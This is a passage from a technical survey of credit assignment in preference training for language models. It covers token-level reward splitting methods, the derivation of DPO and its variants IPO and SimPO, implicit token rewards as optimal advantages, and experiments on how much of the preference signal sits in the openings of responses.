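Other methods still use PPO but first divide the score into token rewards, so that the signal doesn't all arrive at the end of the response. If the token rewards always add up to the original score, every policy earns the same total as before. Training still isn't guaranteed to find the same best policy, because the timing of the rewards also matters. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later.

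In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which set how strongly the network draws on each token when it computes the score. The method averages the weights over the last layer's attention heads, scales them to add up to one over the response, and gives each token a share of the score equal to its scaled weight. This needs almost no extra computation.

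They compared this with ordinary training, where the whole score arrives at the end, and with spreading the score evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task and policy | Score at the end | Even spread | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
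| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain, although an even spread contains no information about which tokens matter. It also kept training stable on long film reviews, where ordinary training often collapsed. In both cases the benefit came largely from having a reward at every step. On the film reviews overall, however, the attention weights clearly helped, and training with them matched ordinary training's best result in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the attention-trained policy's replies to the ordinary policy's 69% of the time.

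Attention weights are never negative, so all tokens in a response receive rewards of the same sign, even if the response opens well and ends badly. In the example, Ab scores zero, so both of its tokens get zero whatever the weights are. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but adding a constant to all of them would change the token rewards.

Chan and colleagues argue that their method leaves the optimal policy unchanged because each token's reward is the change in a running total. The theorem they rely on requires that total to depend only on the text so far, but theirs depends on the finished response, through its score and its attention weights. Suppose the weights split the score of Ag evenly, with 1.10 for A and 1.10 for g. Choosing g over b is worth 2.20, but half of that is given for A, before the policy has made the choice, so PPO doesn't count it towards g. With exact values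 for the new rewards, g gets +0.55 and b gets −0.55, half of what they should. Although the rewards still add up to the full score, training with β = 1 would settle on writing g after A 75% of the time, whereas the best policy does so 90% of the time.

The method in *RED* avoids this problem. It applies the reward model after every token and rewards each token with the change in score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_1, \dots, y_t) - R(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

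The sum is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for every response to it. Each partial score depends only on the text so far, so this is potential shaping, which leaves the exact advantages and the optimal policy unchanged.

This holds even if the partial scores are nonsense. Suppose the reward model gives the prompt 0.55 but gives A alone −1. Then A receives −1.55, g receives 3.20 and b receives +1. These rewards are misleading, but A followed by g still earns 2.20 more than A followed by b. A value network that learned the new rewards exactly would recover the correct advantages. Until it does, the partial scores can help or hurt training, much as the value network's starting predictions can. This is a serious concern because Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models score half-finished responses almost at random.

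Li and colleagues tested their method on question answering and summarisation with three base models. In every case it achieved a higher reward model score than ordinary PPO, but training maximises that score, so this shows better optimisation and not necessarily better replies. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the trained policies with the models they started from, and the table shows the percentages of wins and losses.

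| Base model | Questions, PPO | Questions, with *RED* | Summaries, PPO | Summaries, with *RED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 | 56.5 / 41.5 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 | 61.5 / 30.5 | 67.0 / 23.0 |

The gain is large for the oldest model. The two newer ones won more often on question answering but also lost more often, and only Qwen improved on summaries. Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the normal variation within a response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Training with these noisy rewards still achieved a higher reward model score than ordinary PPO, which suggests the method doesn't need very accurate token credit.

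In the same question-answering experiments, attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO. With LLaMA, attention weights gave an average reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for PPO and 3.48 for *RED*. The gains Chan and colleagues measured don't carry over to every setting.

### Sentences before tokens

People judge a reply by its claims, its tone and whether it follows the instruction, and none of these is a property of a single token. *S2T-RLHF* argues that splitting one noisy judgement into hundreds of token rewards can magnify the noise. It therefore divides the score among sentences first, then adjusts the credit within each sentence.

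To find out how much each sentence matters, the program makes up to three variants of it, each with one word deleted, and measures how the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to estimate the direction in which each sentence influences the score. A formula from bargaining theory turns the estimates into shares, favouring a balanced division over one that gives most of the credit to a single sentence. A small network, trained along with the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

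In the actual PPO update, the program computes one advantage for the whole response and multiplies it by a weight for each token, within fixed limits, rather than treating the shares as separate rewards. The method can concentrate the blame for Ab on b, but it can't give A positive credit in that response.

*S2T-RLHF* proves that its division preserves the total reward, but not that it preserves the optimal policy, which can change. Suppose the weights gave the first token one tenth of the credit in Ag, nine tenths of the blame in Ab, and one tenth of the blame in Bg and Bb. Without the limits, the average credit would be −0.33 for A and −0.11 for B, so training would favour B, the worse opening. The limits make such a reversal less likely, and tight limits would prevent it here.

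The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's policy to ordinary PPO's in 53% of comparisons and PPO's in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. The new method also beat attention weights, by 51.5% to 38%, and *SCAR* (2025), by about 48% to 43%. *SCAR* uses Shapley values from game theory, which credit each piece of text with its average effect on the score when it joins different combinations of the other pieces. When a larger reward model judged replies to other sets of prompts, the new method still beat ordinary PPO every time, but it lost to attention weights on two sets of toxic prompts and to *SCAR* on a set of adversarial ones.

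The evidence that the sentence-based method is more stable is weaker. In one run with a high learning rate, the average reward fell below zero with attention weights and with *SCAR*, but not with the sentence-based method. Over three runs at the normal rate, the sentence-based method's training objective fluctuated less on average than ordinary PPO's, but the reported spread was larger than the difference. Its policy also moved further from the reference policy.

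A training step took 11.7 seconds with ordinary PPO, 13.2 with attention weights, 21.2 with *S2T-RLHF* and 27.0 with *SCAR*. Most of the extra time in *S2T-RLHF* went into scoring the altered sentences.

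## The reward implied by a policy's own probabilities

All of these methods start with a reward model's score and divide it across the response. DPO doesn't use a reward model. Training on each comparison directly adjusts the policy's probabilities for the tokens in both responses.

### Earlier attempts to learn policies directly

Researchers in robotics and control tried to learn policies from comparisons well before DPO. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts such methods by what they learn. Some learn a policy directly, some learn to predict which of two actions an expert would prefer in a given state, and some learn a utility function that scores behaviour, such as an explicit reward model.

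In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learned a policy without a reward in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their expert, a program in the experiments, compares two short runs from the same starting state. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run closer to what that policy would do. Each answer changes how probable different settings of the policy's parameters are, and the method picks the most probable setting it finds. This requires a simulator to generate runs and a measure of the distance between two runs. Wilson and colleagues summed the differences in state and action at each step, but Wirth and colleagues object that a meaningful distance is hard to define for many tasks.

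*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a method that learns a score separate from the policy, although it is sometimes grouped with this work. A robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program fits a linear score to the rankings. The score depends on how much time the robot spends in each of a set of typical sensor and motor readings. A random search then looks for policies that score well. Because the score applies to a whole policy, the method doesn't need to assign credit to individual actions.

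DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the idea of a reward, but writes the reward in terms of the policy.

### From the best policy back to its reward

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with the penalised objective that two-stage RLHF also uses. For one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$, the goal is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

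Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the fraction:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference policy with high-reward responses weighted up. Its values don't add up to one, so it isn't yet a policy. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

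$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \ln Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

In the two-token example with β = 1, Ag has a weight of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and each of the other three responses has a weight of 0.25. The weights add up to 3, so the best policy writes Ag 75% of the time and each of the others 8.3% of the time. Its reward minus divergence is ln 3, or 1.10, compared with 0.81 for always writing Ag. A β of 0.5 would raise the share of Ag to 96%, and a β of 2 would lower it to 50%.

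This formula was known before DPO, but nobody can use it directly to train a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than $10^{2350}$ responses of 500 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

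The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both contain the same $\beta \ln Z(x)$, and it cancels. This leaves a prediction of people's choices that depends only on the best policy and the reference policy. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

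averaged over all pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. This is the loss for an explicit reward model with the implicit reward in place of the score. In the example, the best policy gives these values.

| Response | Reference policy | Best policy | Implicit reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ag | 0.25 | 0.75 | +1.10 | 2.20 |
| Ab, Bg or Bb (each) | 0.25 | 0.083 | −1.10 | 0 |

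The two reward columns differ by 1.10 everywhere, which is β ln 3, the constant that cancels.

Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each policy. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a developer can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once, before training, to avoid keeping both models in memory.

### What the derivation assumes

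The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that β is positive, and that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Language models satisfy the last condition because their final layer never outputs a probability of exactly zero.

Setting $\pi$ equal to $\pi^*$ requires a policy class that can represent any distribution over responses. No real network can do this, and when the network can't represent $\pi^*$, DPO and two-stage RLHF may produce different policies.

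DPO's implicit reward can express any reward differences between responses to the same prompt that an explicit model could. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, exactly one policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. The constant is no longer arbitrary, but it depends on the reference policy, so implicit rewards still can't be used to compare responses to different prompts.

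Equivalence also requires comparisons that determine the reward differences between all responses. Suppose the data only paired Ag with Ab and Bg with Bb. The probability of A would cancel from the DPO loss, so the loss would not favor A over B. An explicit reward model would have the same problem, since no comparison would link the responses that start with A to those that start with B. Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing responses sampled from the reference policy. If the model that wrote the responses isn't available, they first train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use it as the reference policy.

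Two methods with the same optimum can differ in how close they get to it. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every distance from the reference policy, DPO achieved a higher reward, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap in that case, so PPO must have optimised the objective less well, by an amount that depends on its tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The largest models had 6 billion parameters.

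### One coefficient for every token in a pair

Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\, \big[\nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against this gradient, which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ term has the same role as in training an explicit reward model. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy, and shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows.

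With this weighting, training pushes a pair of responses apart less strongly once the policy has learned to rank them. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that simply raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. It produced summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too. Every token in the preferred response gets the same positive coefficient, β times the σ term, and every token in the rejected response gets the negative of that coefficient. A single update therefore doesn't distinguish the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. The tokens' probabilities don't all change by the same amount, because a token that the policy already writes 99% of the time has little room to become more likely, but this difference doesn't depend on how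 much the token contributed to the response's quality.

Even so, a comparison can isolate a mistake if the two responses begin with the same text. Take Ag preferred to Ab:

$$\nabla \ln \pi(Ag) - \nabla \ln \pi(Ab) = \nabla \ln \pi(g \mid A) - \nabla \ln \pi(b \mid A).$$

Both responses contain the term for A, so it cancels, and A gets neither credit nor blame. At the start of training with β = 1, the update raises the log-odds of g against b after A by 0.5 times the learning rate. Reinforcement learning with a single baseline would have assigned blame to A as well as b.

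With Ag preferred to Bb, nothing cancels:

$$\nabla \ln \pi(A) + \nabla \ln \pi(g \mid A) - \nabla \ln \pi(B) - \nabla \ln \pi(b \mid B).$$

On the same scale, this update raises the log-odds of A against B by 0.5 and the log-odds of g against b after A by 0.25. It also raises the log-odds of g against b after B by 0.25, although annotators are indifferent between Bg and Bb. A comparison in which Ag beats Bg has the opposite effect on the ending after B, so the error averages out if both kinds of pair are equally common. DPO depends on this averaging to separate the tokens that matter from those that merely appear in a rejected response.

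In real text, the gradients cancel fully only before the first token where the two responses differ. A sentence that appears later in both responses follows different text in each, so its two gradients generally differ and cancel only in part. A language model also uses the same parameters for every token, so an update aimed at g can still change the probability of A.

The terms of the implicit reward can differ from token to token, even though the update coefficients don't. Interpreting those terms requires a token-level derivation.

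### Changing the loss or the implied reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference that is certain implies an infinite difference in reward. If annotators always chose Ag, the DPO loss would keep falling as the policy moved towards always writing Ag, whatever β was. Preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every preference look certain. In two-stage RLHF, a reward model trained for a limited time gives finite scores, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes how removing the reward model removes this restraint.

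Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a probability. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines this reward as a response's average chance of beating a response from the reference policy, so it can't exceed 1. In the example, Ag has a reward of 0.8 and each other response 0.4, so with β = 1 the best policy writes Ag 33% of the time. If annotators always chose Ag, this share would rise only to 35%, whereas under DPO it would approach 100%. A developer who wants larger changes needs a smaller β.

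The IPO loss uses the same log-ratios as DPO but gives their difference a target:

$$\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

If the difference overshoots the target, the update reverses direction. Credit works as in DPO, where each pair has one coefficient and any opening the two responses share cancels out. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses control only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can drift far from their values under the reference policy, and the preferred response can become less likely.

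Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, change the implied reward itself. They note that DPO can count a pair as correctly ordered while the policy still finds the rejected response more likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%, and training changes these to 2% and 5%. The implicit reward now favours the preferred response, but the policy writes the other one more often. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. This isn't an error under the penalised objective, which weighs people's preferences against the reference policy's habits. SimPO gives up that objective and uses the average log-probability as the reward:

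$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \ln \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. There is no reference policy, and Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting. The loss also subtracts a margin γ from the difference in rewards, so the preferred response has to lead by more before the push weakens. With a margin, the formula no longer gives the probability of a choice. At γ = 1, two responses with equal rewards would each have a 27% chance of beating the other.

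In DPO, every token in a pair of responses has a coefficient of the same size, so the longer response can dominate the update. SimPO averages over length, which divides each token's coefficient by the length of its response. The updates to an opening that both responses share then cancel only if the responses are equally long. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, each token of the opening gets half as much reinforcement as the tokens found only in the preferred response. If the lengths are swapped, training discourages the opening.

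Meng and colleagues compared the three methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each reply against its own. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 | 20.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 35.6 | 44.7 |

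IPO's protection against overconfident preferences didn't produce better chat replies here. Removing SimPO's division by length cut the base Mistral model's win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. The gains in chat didn't extend to mathematics. The instruction-tuned Llama model solved 68.7% of a set of school math problems before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO.

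## What the implicit reward says about single tokens

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes

$$\hat r_t = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is positive if the policy writes the token more often than the reference policy does, and negative if it writes it less often.

In the two-token example, the best policy writes A 83.3% of the time and follows it with g 90% of the time. The reference policy gives every token 50%. With β = 1, the implicit reward is ln(0.833/0.5) = +0.51 for A and ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 for g. In Ab, A still gets +0.51, but b gets ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. B gets −1.10, and the token after it gets 0 because the best policy also writes each ending 50% of the time.

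With these numbers, b gets the blame for the failure of Ab and A gets positive credit, whereas reinforcement learning with a single baseline gave both tokens equal blame. Rafailov and colleagues explain in *From r to Q* where such numbers come from.

### Logits as action-values

The last layer of a language model outputs one number, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum. The best policy under the penalised objective has the same form:

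$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward, minus penalties, when the best policy continues from the text $s$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the corresponding total if the next token is $a$, with $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ counted as part of that token's reward. The best policy's logits, multiplied by $\beta$, can therefore serve as its action-values.

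The Bellman equation connects each position to the next:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

where $V^*$ is zero once the response is complete. It lets us compute all the values by starting at the end. In the example, suppose the whole reward of 2.20 arrives with g. After A, g has an action-value of 2.20 − 0.69 = 1.50 and b has −0.69, so the value of A is $\ln(e^{1.50} + e^{-0.69})$ = ln 5, or 1.61. After B, both endings have −0.69 and the value is 0. At the prompt, A has an action-value of 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92 and B has −0.69, which gives a value of ln 3, or 1.10. This is the best policy's reward minus divergence, as computed earlier from whole responses.

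We can also work back from any set of logits to a reward for each token by treating the logits as action-values and solving the Bellman equation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function matches each set of optimal action-values. Their proof relies on the text never returning to an earlier state, since it only grows. If two reward functions differed, we could work backwards from the end of the text to the first token where they differ. Everything after that token would be the same under both, so the token's action-value would have to differ.

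Every language model, even one without preference training, is therefore the best policy for some reward. That reward may not be sensible, and the logits don't fully determine it. Adding 1 to both logits after A leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the rewards we calculate for g and b rise by 1 and the reward for A falls by 1. The log-ratio avoids this ambiguity because it uses only probabilities. Some later methods train the logits directly as action-values, including *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), designed for reasoning tasks.

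### Reward plus the change in value

Taking the logarithm of the best policy's probability and substituting the Bellman equation gives

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

A token's log-ratio is its reward plus the change in value it causes.

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
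| A | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | +0.51 |
| g after A | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0 | +0.59 |
| b after A | 0 | 1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| B | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Either ending after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When we add up the log-ratios of a response, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the total reward minus the value of the prompt. For Ag this is 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10, which matches 0.51 + 0.59. For Ab it is 0 − 1.10 = −1.10, which matches 0.51 − 1.61. Two responses to the same prompt share the prompt's value, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. This value is the same constant $\beta \ln Z(x)$ that canceled in the original derivation.

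Rafailov and colleagues call the log-ratio the optimal advantage, but with their definition of $Q^*$, the difference $Q^* - V^*$ is $\beta \ln \pi^*$, because $Q^*$ includes the reference policy's log-probability. *ShiQ* (2025) keeps the reference policy as a separate factor, so the advantage is the log-ratio.

This advantage differs from the one PPO estimates because it assumes that the best policy writes the rest of the response, and because it leaves out the penalty on the current token. Under the reference policy, g had an advantage of +1.10 and b had −1.10. The best policy already writes g nine times out of ten, so g exceeds what was expected by less and b falls short by more. Including the penalty would bring every advantage at the optimum to zero, since the penalty on a token is its log-ratio with the sign reversed, so nothing would push reinforcement learning away from the best policy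 once it gets there.

### Why this division keeps the best policy

The change-in-value term is an example of the potential-based shaping that *RED* also relies on. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed it in 1999. A potential Φ gives a number to every state, which here means every partial text. Shaping adds the change in potential to each token's reward:

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

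In tasks with a discount factor γ, the added term is $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

If the potential of every finished response is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(prompt) from the total reward of every response to that prompt. As before, this term cancels when responses are compared, so the differences between them, the predicted preferences and the best policy all stay the same. DPO's log-ratios use $V^*$ as the potential.

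Other ways of adding reward have no such guarantee, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out for milestone bonuses. If a developer gave a bonus of 1 for writing A, the best policy would start with A 93% of the time instead of 83%. A shaping bonus of 1 for A would subtract the same 1 from both g and b, leaving the policy unchanged. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the classical guarantee requires the potential to stay fixed during policy training, so it doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy.

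### What determines the division

An explicit reward model can settle on late, shared or early credit in the example, since all three give the same totals. The implicit reward can't, because the policy's probabilities have to add up to one after every partial text. In terms of token rewards, this means

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta} = 1 \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Late credit, where g gets 2.20 and every other token gets 0, breaks this rule after A, where the sum is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. To fix it, we subtract ln 5, or 1.61, from both g and b, and add 1.61 to A so the totals stay the same. The sum at the prompt is now 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so we subtract ln 3, or 1.10, from both A and B. This leaves A with +0.51, g with +0.59, b with −1.61 and B with −1.10. Starting from shared or early credit leads to the same four numbers.

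*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) works in the other direction, calculating the token probabilities by adding up the best policy's probabilities for all responses that share an opening. Ag has a probability of 75% and Ab has 8.3%, so A has 83.3%. The probability of g after A is therefore 75/83.3, or 90%.

The division therefore comes from a mathematical constraint and doesn't show which token people had in mind. One annotator might like A for its own sake, and another might care only about g when it follows A. If they make the same choices between complete responses, DPO assigns the same credit in both cases.

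The division also depends on the reference policy. Suppose it already wrote g after A 90% of the time. The rewards of the four responses would be the same as before, but g's credit would fall from +0.59 to +0.09, because the reference policy would already be likely to write g. A token's credit can't exceed β ln(1/π_ref), since no probability is greater than one, but it has no lower limit. A token that the reference policy writes 99% of the time can get at most 0.01β, however important it is, while one that it writes once in 10,000 times can get up to 9.2β.

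A small β makes this asymmetry stronger. With β = 0.1 and the original reference policy, A and g get only 0.07 each, while B and b get −2.06 and −2.13. Good tokens receive almost no reward, and mistakes receive nearly their full penalty. This is close to the regret that robotics researchers use to learn from comparisons.

### From the ideal policy to a trained one

All of this describes the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective. A trained model's log-ratios are also optimal advantages, but for whatever reward that model is optimal for, even if training went badly. The result therefore can't show that a real model credits the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

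DPO gives all the tokens in a response the same coefficient, so differences in credit have to build up over many comparisons. Averaged over all pairs of responses, the first update in the example raises the log-odds of A over B and of g over b after A by equal amounts, and leaves the endings after B unchanged. Further training moves the two log-odds to 1.61 and 2.20. Real training data contains only a few responses to each prompt, often a single pair, so the model has to learn which tokens matter by generalising across prompts.

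The derivation also requires each token to lead to a known next state. If a model calls a search engine, the results may be better or worse than expected. The log-ratio of the model's last token before the results arrive contains the average value over possible results, and the difference between the actual value and that average doesn't cancel from the sum. DPO would treat this luck as if the model's tokens had caused it. Rafailov and colleagues suggest training web-browsing agents with DPO, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

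### Inserted errors and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier experiments. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The wrong salary and job title stood out with low values, while the other tokens changed little. The second error was still visible, so the first had not lowered the credit of every token after it.

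They show two more cases, in which the model picked out an invented "busted knee" and a wrongly mentioned iPhone. These results are encouraging, but Rafailov and colleagues present them as qualitative and call for a larger study. Three examples are too few to measure how often the model misses an error or marks a correct token as wrong. The inserted errors were also false statements that contradicted the post, which are easier to locate than a weak argument or poor emphasis.

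The second experiment used the log-ratios indirectly. Many methods improve a model's output by searching for the continuation with the highest sum of reward so far and estimated value of the remainder. For the best policy, that sum equals β times the log-probability of the chosen tokens, plus a constant for the prompt. Searching for the most probable text should therefore find high-reward text without a separate value network.

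Beam search does this by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the human-preferred ones on 256 test posts. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as overoptimisation of the learned reward.

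The gain is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence about token credit. Beam search can also improve text from models without preference training, and a policy could rank complete summaries well while dividing the credit among their tokens poorly.

### How much of the signal comes early

If log-ratios measure changes in value, their running total halfway through a response should predict how the response will turn out. Nikulkov trained implicit models on the same comparisons as the explicit ones discussed earlier. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each type identified the preferred response. The "smoothed" model is Nikulkov's explicit model, trained to make its partial scores predict the final score.

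| Starting model | Half response, ordinary explicit | Half response, smoothed explicit | Half response, implicit | Whole response, ordinary explicit | Whole response, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 92.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 88.7 | 79.7 | 93.2 | 83.4 |
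| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 82.6 |

The implicit reward is far better than an ordinary explicit model on half responses, without any extra terms in the loss. But it hardly improves beyond 4 billion parameters, and it is less accurate than the explicit model on whole responses at every model size. Nikulkov trained the implicit models with different software and a much lower learning rate, so some of that gap may come from the training setup.

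In every row, the implicit reward also gains only 4 to 5 percentage points from the second half of a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, studied this pattern by cutting off the ends of responses in preference datasets. They kept the original labels, trained small explicit reward models on the openings alone, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on openings from the Skywork dataset and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. All figures are percentages.

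| Share of each response kept | 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, Skywork data | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Reward model accuracy, UltraFeedback data | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Reward model accuracy, RLHFlow data | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| DPO policy's win rate, Skywork data | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

Discarding half of every response barely reduced performance, and on one dataset it improved it. When only a quarter was kept, DPO gave no benefit over the starting model, which already had a win rate of 21.5%. Some categories changed much more than the averages. On the Skywork data, keeping 40% of each response lowered the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%.

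Qi and colleagues then compared an existing DPO-trained model with its reference policy, token by token. The two diverged most at the start of a response and less as it went on. In another test, they let the DPO policy write only the opening and the reference policy write the rest. For a given total divergence from the reference policy, these responses received higher rewards from an explicit reward model than responses written by blending the two policies at every token.

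The advantage reading predicts this if openings usually reveal how a response will turn out. A token gets credit when it changes the expected outcome, which may happen long before the response ends. In the example, B gets its full −1.10 and the next token gets nothing. Qi and colleagues describe a model that is asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger and gives its answer, right or wrong, in the first sentence.

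The concentration may also come from the datasets. If preferred responses tend to open in a recognisable style, a model can learn that style and ignore the content that follows. Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people want.

Training on openings also fails when the decisive token comes late. If we kept only the first token in the example, responses starting with A would beat those starting with B 70% of the time. DPO would learn to write A 70% of the time but nothing about g and b, so it would write Ag 35% of the time instead of 75%.

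### Tests of credit for individual tokens and steps

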